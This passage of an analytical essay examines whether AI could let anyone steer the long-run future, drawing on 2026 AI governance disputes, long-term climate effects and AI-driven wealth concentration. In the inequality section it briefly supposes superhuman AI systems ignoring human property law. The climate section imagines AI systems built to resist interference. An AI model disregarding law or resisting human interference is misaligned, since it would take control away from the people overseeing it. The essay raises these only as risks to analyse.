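One reply is that doing nothing also shapes the future. If longtermists kept quiet, other people's choices would determine the outcome, and those people have no mandate from the unborn either. Every generation builds cities, burns fuel and writes constitutions without its descendants' consent, and it could hardly act at all if it always needed that consent.

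So the legitimacy of an influence can't depend on the consent of future people. But some influences are still less legitimate than others. Parents who teach a child their religion affect her whole life, but she can give it up when she is older. If they could alter her brain so that she never would, they would be doing something much worse, even if the religion were true. A constitution that AGI enforced forever would be like altering the child's brain, while an ordinary constitution is more like teaching her. Whether anyone should ever fix humanity's course in that way, even temporarily, is a separate question.

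Longtermists also point out that future people have no political voice. MacAskill calls them "utterly disenfranchised" (quoted in Karpf, *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*). This is true, and it is a good reason to have institutions that look after their interests. But future people can't contradict anyone who claims to represent them. Suppose there will be 10¹³ future people, the lowest estimate Thorstad cites, and each gets one vote alongside the eight billion people alive now. The living would have fewer than one vote in a thousand, so whoever claimed to represent future people would outvote them on everything, and would hold a larger share of the vote the more future people there were.

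Many longtermists, however, want power dispersed. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that longtermists should be liberals who protect freedom in the far future. He thinks this could justify some limits on freedom today, for example to slow climate change, but expects that measures to protect present and future freedom will often coincide. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. On this view, longtermism's main task would be to build better institutions, and philosophers would have less reason to try to change history by themselves. The AI researchers who warn about coups also want more people to be able to check the power of AI's owners.

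This reply works well against the picture of longtermists as would-be conquerors, but it does not fully answer Schliesser's objection. Some people sincerely believe that everyone should live under one religious law, and longtermists who want to prevent this are imposing their own preference for dispersed power on them. Longtermists can answer that dispersed power leaves these people free to argue for their law and to live by it themselves, whereas a religious world government would not give others the same freedom.

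### Who controls frontier AI in 2026?

O’Sullivan imagines executives in charge of the technology, and Schliesser worries about philosophers. In 2026, governments have repeatedly overruled the executives.

In June an American executive order announced a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that companies now face licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release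 information about the framework.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic went further, because it concerned how the government could use a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

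In October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. This is sensible because no government can get a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) back once a company has published them.

A government took a leading developer's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, and the developer complied. These events count against the claim that a few companies already rule. So far, they also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people and institutions will keep control of AI.

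The critics have a stronger case on authority. An elected president has a stronger claim to make such decisions than a chief executive does, and the courts have at least reviewed the Pentagon's actions. But the public can't judge a framework that the government won't describe. The Pentagon case also raises a problem for simply moving power from companies to the state. A private company had no mandate to set military policy, but it was trying to protect citizens from surveillance by their own government, and the government treated the company's ability to do so as a threat. If the state removes that ability, citizens will depend more on courts and elections to restrain the government.

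If decisions in Washington or Beijing helped to settle the long-run future, nearly everyone alive would have as little formal influence over them as people not yet born. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and the Communist Party doesn't have to win competitive elections in China.

So far, though, neither government has done anything that resembles steering over millennia. Withdrawing a model for nineteen days is a veto, and a later government could abandon the framework. The framework also focuses on models that companies are about to release. The models that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography were still unreleased, and the US government had to rely on their makers to learn what the models had found.

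## What does climate change imply for the claim?

Governments' decisions about coal, oil and gas will almost certainly still matter in ten thousand years, while nothing they have done with AI so far seems likely to. Climate change is the best-documented way people alive now are altering the distant future, so it is a good test of the claim that AI could let someone steer that future. It is mainly relevant to the parts of the claim about persistence, control and foresight.

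### How long carbon dioxide stays in the air

People often say that carbon dioxide lasts about a century in the atmosphere. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) explains where such figures come from. At the time, the air held about 200 billion tonnes of extra carbon, and the ocean and the land were each taking up about two billion tonnes a year. Dividing the extra carbon by the ocean's uptake gives 100 years, and including the land's uptake gives 50.

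This would be right if the air lost the same percentage of its extra carbon each year. With an average lifetime of 100 years, less than a hundredth of 1% of a release would be left after 1,000 years. But seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which reduces how much more it can absorb. In the nine computer models that Archer and colleagues compared, 20% to 35% of the gas was still in the air once air and ocean had reached a balance, which takes 200 to 2,000 years. Reactions with calcium carbonate, the material of seashells and limestone, remove more of it over the next few thousand years. The slow weathering of igneous rock removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years.

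About 55 million years ago, in an event similar to current climate change, a large amount of carbon entered the air and ocean fairly abruptly. Deep-sea sediments show that the recovery took about 150,000 years.

Tarsney's calculation of how long a benefit lasts also gave most of the weight to a very slow rate of decay. That rate was unlikely, but nobody could rule it out. By contrast, chemists know that part of every large release of carbon dioxide will leave the atmosphere very slowly.

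### Sea level over ten thousand years

Ice sheets respond even more slowly than the air. *Consequences of twenty-first-century policy for multi-millennial climate and sea-level change* (Clark, Shakun and colleagues, 2016) models four futures in which people emit between 1,280 and 5,120 billion tonnes of carbon after 2000. Sea level rises by about 25 metres over 10,000 years in the lowest case and 52 metres in the highest. Even in the lowest case, the sea would eventually cover land where 1.3 billion people, 19% of the world's population, lived in 2010.

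A sea-level rise of 25 metres over 10,000 years averages 25 centimetres a century, which people could adapt to. But Clark and colleagues expect the rate to reach two to four metres a century at times, which last occurred more than 8,000 years ago.

More recent studies mostly look less far ahead. In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the sea would rise by 2300 if all emissions stopped on a given date. Emissions up to 2020 alone would raise it by about 0.3 metres. Continuing on roughly the path of current policies until 2090 would add another 0.8 metres, but very strict cuts could prevent 0.6 metres of that addition.

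Coulon, Klose and colleagues (2025), in *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution*, found that Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 2100 would be much the same with low or very high emissions. By 2300 it would be between −0.09 and 1.74 metres with low emissions, and between 0.73 and 5.95 metres with very high ones. The effect of today's choice gets easier to see further into the future, even though forecasts usually get worse with distance. The size of the effect remains very uncertain. If the climate of 2300 then held until 3000, Antarctica would add about 6 metres with very high emissions in one of the two ice models and nearly 14 in the other.

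Some of the loss may be irreversible. Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, slowly warmed a model of 18 Antarctic basins and let the ice settle at each temperature. They found that between 1 and 2°C of warming, West Antarctica eventually loses about 40% of the ice that matters for sea level, enough to raise it by about 2.1 metres. The world has already warmed by about 1.3°C. Returning to the pre-industrial temperature probably wouldn't restore the ice, because the West Antarctic sheet would regrow to its present size only if the world became at least a degree colder than that.

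### Better evidence for a different claim

The climate evidence is far stronger than the evidence for AI lock-in. It rests on well-understood chemistry, several independent models and records of past warming. The evidence that an AI-run institution could last for a million years consists of engineering arguments about a machine nobody has built and experiments in which AI models kept to a goal for 30 steps.

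Climate change shows that what people do this century could still matter in 10,000 years. But it doesn't make lock-in through AI more likely. Carbon dioxide lasts because the weathering of rocks removes it slowly, whereas a regime has to defeat opponents who learn from their failures.

Warming is also not an example of steering, because nobody burned coal with the aim of melting Antarctica. Emissions come from billions of separate decisions, many of them made under competitive pressure, so they are more like gradual disempowerment than a dictator's plan. A successful effort to end emissions would be closer to steering, since it would be deliberate and scientists can confidently predict the direction of its effect on sea level. But that effect would not determine who holds power or which values guide them.

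The long-run physical effects of emissions are also easier to predict than whether those effects will be good or bad. Andrey Ganopolski and two colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2016 that moderate further emissions would postpone the next ice age by at least 100,000 years. People alive in 60,000 years might be grateful for that. It is still a poor reason to emit more now, because the harm comes much sooner and is much more certain.

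### Do longtermists rank climate too low?

In *The precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Many people who worry about the climate find this hundredfold gap absurd.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of an existential catastrophe, which is one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. A famine that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. Ord looked for ways in which warming could make recovery impossible and didn't find a convincing one. For AI, he started from the view, common among experts at the time, that AI able to outperform people at almost every task had about an even chance of arriving this century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies roughly a one-in-five chance of existential catastrophe if such AI arrives.

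Toby Ord could not have calculated his risk estimates for climate change or AI from data. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not treat them as objective or precise, and that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". If his estimate was ten times too low for climate change and ten times too high for AI, the two risks would be equal.

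The best-known challenge comes from Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*. Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, and ten others argue that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of warming, including the collapse of societies worldwide and human extinction. They give four reasons for concern:

- Changes in climate played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
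- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars between countries or the spread of disease.
- Damage to food, water and economies could build up until many systems fail together.
- A hotter world might be unable to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

By one estimate, around two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. About 30 million do now, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The estimate assumes fairly high emissions and fast population growth.

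Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that catastrophes deserve study but thought scientists and the public already overemphasized them, partly through heavy use of RCP8.5, a scenario with extremely high emissions. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and his co-authors maintained that such risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

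Ord has since become less worried about climate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years after the book, he says it is now clear that the world is not on the RCP8.5 path. Kemp and colleagues had pointed out that RCP8.5 was the scenario closest to total emissions up to then, while accepting that cheap renewable energy might change this. Both statements can be true, since theirs is about past emissions and Ord's is about future ones.

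Ord's other reason concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, used to give a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It now gives 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance that the true figure is below 5°C. Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that it is above 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's estimate, because together they would imply a 13% chance that the true figure is between 4.5 and 5°C.

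Ord was somewhat reassured about AI by the shift to language models, which were trained on a vast amount of text about human values and were not agents pursuing goals when he spoke. There is less reason for reassurance now, because developers have turned language models into agents that work for hours on their own.

These updates favour Ord's ranking, but the second and fourth reasons in *Climate Endgame* are a problem for any list that estimates each danger separately. Suppose climate stress makes states more hostile and so raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 11%. That extra percentage point is ten times Ord's estimate for climate, which is 1 in 1,000. Even a rise from 10% to 10.1% would double climate's contribution. Ord's book does discuss "risk factors" that make other catastrophes likelier, with war between great powers as the main example, but his climate estimate doesn't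 include such effects.

Nobody has measured how much warming increases the danger from AI, so this doesn't establish that climate should come first. But it does make the small number for climate change in Ord's table a weak reason to ignore it. If the table is right, its 1 in 10 chance that AI destroys humanity's potential supports only the claim that AI is dangerous, not the claim that anyone could use it to steer the long-run future.

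### The electricity AI needs

AI runs on physical hardware that uses electricity and gives off heat, though descriptions of digital minds that copy themselves and live for millions of years can obscure this. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, projects that this will double by 2030 to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, which is about 3% of the electricity the world uses today. It attributes roughly three-quarters of the increase to AI.

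The agency also expects physical shortages to hold growth back. Developers are waiting for grid connections, memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Their plans for Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and they won't build everything they have announced.

These limits could make progress slower than the fast timetables assume. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 100-fold over five years. If the electricity going to AI grew fivefold in that time, each unit of it would have to do about 20 times as much computing. Chip efficiency has been improving much more slowly than that. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference without any new power stations, but whether they could keep doing so depends on the software feedback loop.

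A shortage of transformers is a reason to expect delay, however, and companies can eventually build more transformers. For energy to prevent lock-in altogether, an AI-run institution would have to need more power than the world could ever supply. The hungriest version is the one in which a separate AI watches each person all the time. The eight chips per person that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had in mind would have drawn about 400 watts each in 2022. For eight billion people, that comes to

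$$8\times10^{9}\times 3.2\ \text{kW}\times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}\approx 224{,}000\ \text{terawatt-hours a year}$$

or about seven times the world's present electricity supply. Universal surveillance of this kind was therefore impossible in 2022 at any price. If chips became 100 times more efficient, it would take about 7% of today's supply, which a determined government could find. A more modest institution that watched only laboratories, weapons and rockets would need far less.

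Energy use may matter more for control. A large data centre is hard to hide, can easily be disconnected, and needs land, permits and a grid operator's consent. As long as AI depends on such places, governments can use these constraints to restrain the companies that own them. But a government that wants to seize the technology would also know where to send troops.

The AI industry may also affect the long-run future through its emissions, even if no AI system ever governs anything. At about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the current world average, generating 1,000 terawatt-hours a year would release 400 million tonnes annually, or roughly 1% of emissions from energy. That is a small share, but its effects would be long-lasting. Clark and colleagues estimate that emitting another 470 billion tonnes of carbon after 2000 would raise the sea by about nine metres over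 10,000 years, which works out to about two centimetres per billion tonnes. At that rate, a century of data centres at the 2030 level, with no cleaner electricity, would emit about 11 billion tonnes of carbon and eventually raise the sea by about 20 centimetres.

### Could AI solve the problem?

Some leading figures in the industry think AI's emissions are worth it. In a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's Sam Altman listed fixing the climate among the triumphs AI would eventually make commonplace. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, said that October that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it.

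Two estimates from 2025 suggest that AI could prevent more emissions than it causes. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency expected emissions from data centres' electricity to rise from 180 million tonnes a year to 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. It calculated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues were more hopeful in *Green and intelligent*, estimating that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year, while adding 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

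The worst and best combinations of Stern's figures would give a net saving of between 1.6 and 5 billion tonnes, or about 3% to 9% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions. That would be very welcome, but it wouldn't stop the sea from rising further. Clark and colleagues point out that net emissions have to reach zero for that to happen.

The emissions AI could save are also less certain than those it will cause, because data centres will use electricity whatever happens, while the savings depend on millions of firms and households changing what they do. The International Energy Agency warned that nothing then under way would ensure such widespread adoption, and that without it the effect could be marginal. The top of Stern's range depends largely on people eating less meat and dairy because AI has helped to improve the substitutes. AI can also help oil companies find and pump more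 oil.

People who think the obstacles are political argue that engineers already know how to build wind farms, solar panels and heat pumps, and that progress often waits for a permit, a subsidy or a vote. Clark and colleagues note that much innovation happens while people deploy a technology rather than in the laboratory, so they ask for changes to energy regulation, financial incentives and international agreements. The queue for grid connections that now delays data centres has delayed wind and solar farms for years, and an AI that designed a better solar panel would not shorten it.

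AGI might change this by making clean energy and carbon removal so cheap that politics mattered less. Removing a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne would cost $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output. At $10 a tonne it would cost $10 trillion, which a few rich countries could pay over several decades without waiting for the others. So if AI becomes as powerful as the steering argument assumes, much of the warming may not last for thousands of years, although removing the carbon wouldn't bring back the melted ice in West Antarctica. If AI turns out to be less powerful, carbon dioxide is more likely than AI to be this century's most lasting legacy.

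Even so, Schmidt's bet looks poor. We can cut emissions without giving up on AI, and we won't need future machines to remove carbon that we never emit.

### Would a hotter world still agree?

Schliesser doubts that great powers under climate stress would found an AI-run institution together, which is partly a prediction about how people behave when things get worse. Kemp and colleagues share some of his pessimism. They overlaid a map of extreme heat projected for around 2070 on a map of politically fragile states and found a striking overlap. But they call this a rough proxy, since it uses 2021 measures of fragility. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, are also not among the most fragile states.

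A shared danger can bring rivals together, but perhaps not for the centuries that climate change will last. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a visible threat, but he concluded from the Covid pandemic that such unity lasts a few months before people divide along the usual national and political lines.

Climate diplomacy is a discouraging precedent. Kemp and colleagues observed in 2022 that emissions were still rising after thirty years of negotiation about a problem whose physics nearly every government accepts. An agreement to hand lasting power to AI systems would require states to give up much more, on much weaker evidence. The comparison isn't exact, though. Each country is tempted to leave emissions cuts to others, since it benefits from a stable climate either way, whereas a pact to rule the world with AI would reward its members and could shut everyone else out. The two or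 three strongest powers might therefore find such a pact easier to make than a climate treaty among nearly two hundred countries.

Climate stress probably makes an agreement among the great powers about AGI less likely, but mainly if AGI arrives late. If it arrives in the 2030s, the climate will be only slightly warmer than today's, and the powers' rivalry over AI itself will probably affect them more. If it arrives in 2090, they may have spent decades arguing about migrants, food and rivers. Climate stress does not stop a single state from dominating the others without their agreement.

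A hotter world could make a lasting institution more likely in one way. Some scientists have considered cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, a danger that Kemp and colleagues call "termination shock". Clark and colleagues add that unless people also removed the carbon, the spraying would have to continue without interruption for tens of thousands of years. No human institution has lasted that long, so governments that depended on the spraying would have good reason to want one that could. They might give the job to AI systems built to resist interference, and later generations could then shut those systems down safely only if someone had first removed the carbon.

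## Would AI fix today's inequalities in place?

No great fortune has lasted for thousands of years. Heirs spend them, wars and taxes shrink them, and newcomers with better businesses overtake the old families. Some economists think AI could end this turnover, so that whoever is richest when machines replace workers would stay richest indefinitely. If so, present inequality would affect both who controls the long-run future and how long that control lasts. Critics of longtermism also object on moral grounds that a wealthy few have taken it upon themselves to plan the far future while neglecting people who are poor today.

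### When income comes only from owning things

In rich countries, the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and everything else productive besides labour) have historically received between 20% and 40% of income, and workers have received the rest. If AI and robots did all the work, nearly all income would go to whoever owned them. A family's share of the world's wealth would then depend on how much it started with, what return it earned and how much of that return it saved.

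Small differences would add up. Take a group that owns 1% of all wealth, and let its holdings grow by 5% a year while everybody else's grow by 3%. After t years, the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's is

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.05}{1.03}\right)^t$$

This reaches 1 after about 240 years, when the group owns half of everything. After another 240 years it owns 99%.

The result would be the same if everyone earned 5% but people outside the group spent two-fifths of their returns, so the group's members wouldn't have to be better investors. Higher returns could speed up the process. In an economy where robots built more robots, the group's wealth might grow by 50% a year and everyone else's by 30%, and the group would own half of everything in about 32 years.

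At the original rates, though, the group's whole advantage would be cancelled if a misfortune halved its wealth relative to everyone else's once every 36 years. To fix inequality in place, AI would therefore have to keep the wealth of the rich growing faster than everyone else's and protect it from whatever has broken up fortunes in the past.

### Wrong about the past, right about the future?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless a large shock or heavy redistribution interrupts it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcast host, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

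They think he was wrong because capital has always needed workers. People have only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As the rich accumulated hammers, each new one earned less, and the people who could swing them earned more. Robots that could do everything a worker does would remove this correction. Their owners could keep adding robots without running short of workers, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

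Capital ownership is much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of the shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Much of poorer people's wealth is housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an automated economy.

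Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the coefficient to keep rising, though, because the rich tend to save more and can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

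New entrepreneurs have often overtaken old money, but this would stop once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody already owned. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to put their wealth in trusts that forbid their heirs to spend the capital.

### How far would labour's share fall?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that this argument assumes an extreme outcome. AI could raise capital's share of income from 30% to 70% without raising it to 100%. Labour's share vanishes only if machines become perfect substitutes for people, or if capital keeps growing forever. Capital grows only while new machines earn enough to repay savers for waiting and to cover their own loss of value. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware makes it obsolete. If savers also want a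 3% return, each new machine has to return 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist.

A robot that could build a copy of itself in six months would easily meet that threshold, but perhaps not once land or energy ran short. Albrecht is right that nobody has shown it would keep meeting the threshold forever.

His distinction matters a great deal for living standards. If workers still received 20% of all income, shared equally, and the rest were divided in proportion to today's American shareholdings, the poorest half would get about 11% of the total. Without wages, that share would be 1%. The distinction matters less for control, because the richest 1% would get about 43% of all income with wages and 54% without them.

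People may also go on wanting some things from other people, such as live music. Trammell considers this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he imagines someone whose satisfaction is

$$10\,(1-e^{-K})+(1-e^{-L})$$

Here K is the quantity of goods from machines and L the quantity from human workers. Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction, and human-made goods at most one. If L stays at 1 while K grows, labour's share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that nobody will pay much for another one.

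Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, partly because other things, such as natural beaches, would stay scarce too. Going to a human concert would also mean missing entertainment that was better in every way except for not having human performers. Some buyers might never have enough machines. In an arms race, for example, a government would keep valuing extra weapons however many it had, because it would want more than its rivals. The arms race is the most relevant example for steering the long-run future, since anyone who wanted control would keep spending on it after everyone else had all the goods they could use.

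A more basic objection is that the owners might not be human. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why AI systems that can outthink people at everything would respect human property claims. If the law let AI systems own property, they would probably be the best investors and end up with most of it, and if it didn't, they might ignore the law. Either way, the gap between rich and poor people would matter less than the gap between people and machines. Trammell and Patel's forecast therefore applies only if people solve alignment and property law survives, and property law has often not survived much smaller upheavals.

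### Countries without much capital

For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have plenty of underused labour, and imported machines and methods can quickly make it more productive. Trammell and Patel credit Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that poor countries could no longer catch up this way once machines could replace their labour. Each country's income would then depend on how much capital it already had.

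Today, a country with a tenth of a rich country's income per person could catch up in about 80 years by growing at 5% a year while the rich country grew at 2%. If both lived entirely off capital, earned the same return on it and saved the same share of that return, the poor country's income per person would remain a tenth of the rich country's indefinitely, though both might become far richer than any country is now.

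Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but only about 5% of the world's income goes to the owners of natural resources. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, their share of world income would not pass that figure for a long time. They don't own them all, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 United Nations Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, warned of a more immediate risk. It said AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries, because their access to electricity, computing power and skills is already so unequal. Better infrastructure and schools could fix much of that inequality. The problem Korinek and Stiglitz describe would be harder to fix, because a well-educated workforce would no longer attract investment in a fully automated economy.

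### Who owns AI in 2026?

Capital's share of income in American business outside farming has recently risen to as much as 44%. Trammell and Patel mention this but don't attribute it to AI. There would be little reason to, since most companies still report that AI has had no effect on their profits.

Wealth has also become more concentrated. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports Federal Reserve figures showing that the richest 1% of American households held 22.8% of the country's wealth in 1989 and 32.5% in mid-2026, the highest share on record. The poorest half held 2.3%. The increase in the top share implies that the wealth of the richest 1% grew about 1.3% a year faster than everyone else's. If this continued, they would own half of the total in about 55 years.

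However, they would not be the same people. Households enter and leave the top 1%, so the growing concentration in these figures doesn't mean that anyone's fortune lasts. Anthropic's founders, who started the company in 2021, are an example of this turnover.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That day the investor Steven Rattner posted a chart estimating that its founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, just above the $432 billion owned by the poorest third of American households. The share counts behind such estimates come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, counts about 1.69 billion shares for the seven co-founders. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion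 options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares in other forms. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these holdings were worth roughly $440 billion, within 2% of Rattner's figure.

The next day the price fell to about $89, and the founders and employees dropped below the poorest third again. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, puts their holdings at about $350 billion with the price near $88, though the same share counts give about $400 billion at that price. The comparison is striking partly because the poorest third own so little, about $9,600 per household. The $433 billion was only about 0.2% of all American household wealth. But Anthropic is one of several companies, and Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, notes that OpenAI is aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

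The listing also illustrates Trammell and Patel's point about private companies. Employees could buy shares for an average of $2.91, and investors in the last private round paid the equivalent of $58.90. Someone who bought on the open market when trading began paid $111.50 and had lost 13% by the end of the day.

### Who would own the galaxies?

Patel introduced his essay with Trammell by predicting that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. Whether that happens depends on how people divide up space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory there, but nobody has agreed on a rule for dividing distant star systems among private owners.

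An auction would turn shares of wealth into shares of territory. If Americans divided their part of the galaxy according to present wealth, the poorest half would get 2.3% of it, or 1% if the division followed shareholdings. Someone who starts with nothing on Earth can still build a new business, but nobody can create more galaxies, so the first division might be permanent if owners could defend their claims and never had to sell.

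Giving territory to whoever arrives first would reward speed. If two rivals launched equally fast craft a year apart, the first would win every star it aimed at. But if the first travelled at half the speed of light and the second at 55%, the second would overtake it after 5.5 light years, when the first could have reached only Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. So an early launch would bring little advantage without the best technology, which the richest claimants would probably own.

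Even if everyone were given an equal share of the stars, ownership might not stay equal. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, enough for each of about eight billion people to have a dozen. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, but many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers went on to control whole industries. Someone without a wage might sell distant stars just as readily, so a rule meant to keep ownership equal would also need to restrict sales.

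### Abundance, taxes and shares for everyone

Mowshowitz doubts that inequality of this kind would be a problem in itself. If he and his family had a thousand times what they have now and never aged, he wouldn't mind someone else owning galaxies. If world output grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as the world produces today. Shared equally, that would give every person roughly $14,000 a year, many times the threshold for extreme poverty.

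This is a strong reply to the fear that ordinary people would starve, provided somebody collected the tax. It doesn't address the fear that a few people would make all the important decisions, and Mowshowitz agrees that great wealth tends to turn into power.

Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital. In the example with growth rates of 5% and 3%, taking 1.9% of the group's wealth each year would keep its share from rising. With growth rates of 50% and 30%, the tax would have to be 13%. It would also have to cover nearly the whole world, because robot factories could move anywhere. A country that attracted enough of them might soon outgrow any countries that tried to punish it for being a tax haven.

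Albrecht replies that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers while wages still mattered. If savers insist on 4% after tax and a government takes half of their returns, companies have to pay 8% to attract investment. They then build fewer machines, each worker has less to work with, and wages fall. This is a good reason to be careful about such a tax during the transition. The argument is weaker once wages are a tiny part of income, because most people would then have little pay to lose and could live on the tax revenue.

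Others prefer to tax what people spend. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned in equal payments, wouldn't discourage saving. But it wouldn't keep capital from concentrating among a few owners. Everyone could live comfortably under such a tax while a few families owned every robot, including military ones.

It is also unclear why the owners would keep paying. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might retain some power because technology will let more of them cause serious damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, replies that viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state run by machines. A state that feared such attacks would also have a reason to want fewer citizens. His reply seems right, which makes it more important to redistribute early, while voters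 and workers still have ordinary ways to insist on it.

Wide ownership would give people income without a yearly political fight. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If the board added shares every time, the fund would reach 25% after the company had grown about 58-fold. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. But the public might receive money without getting any say, because Anthropic owns the fund and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), hadn't disclosed who would oversee it or benefit from it.

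Ownership and control can also separate in other ways. Anthropic's founders own only about 10% of the company, but they decide together how its controlling share votes. Bostrom has proposed merging the leading AI projects into a few giant companies, or a single one, that anyone could invest in and that governments would regulate like utilities. This would spread the profits widely, but a would-be dictator would have fewer organisations to capture.

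### The people who are poor now

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They think the pursuit of AGI harms marginalised people and concentrates power in the name of benefiting humanity. They want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead.

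The philosopher Alice Crary makes a related criticism of longtermism and effective altruism. She argues that they direct attention away from the economic and political arrangements that cause suffering now, and that their rich supporters benefit from those arrangements. The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in 2020 that Western technology companies were repeating colonial patterns in Africa by exporting systems that reflected their values and interests and leaving Africans dependent on them. She was criticizing the industry, not longtermism, but she raises the same question of whose outlook AI will spread.

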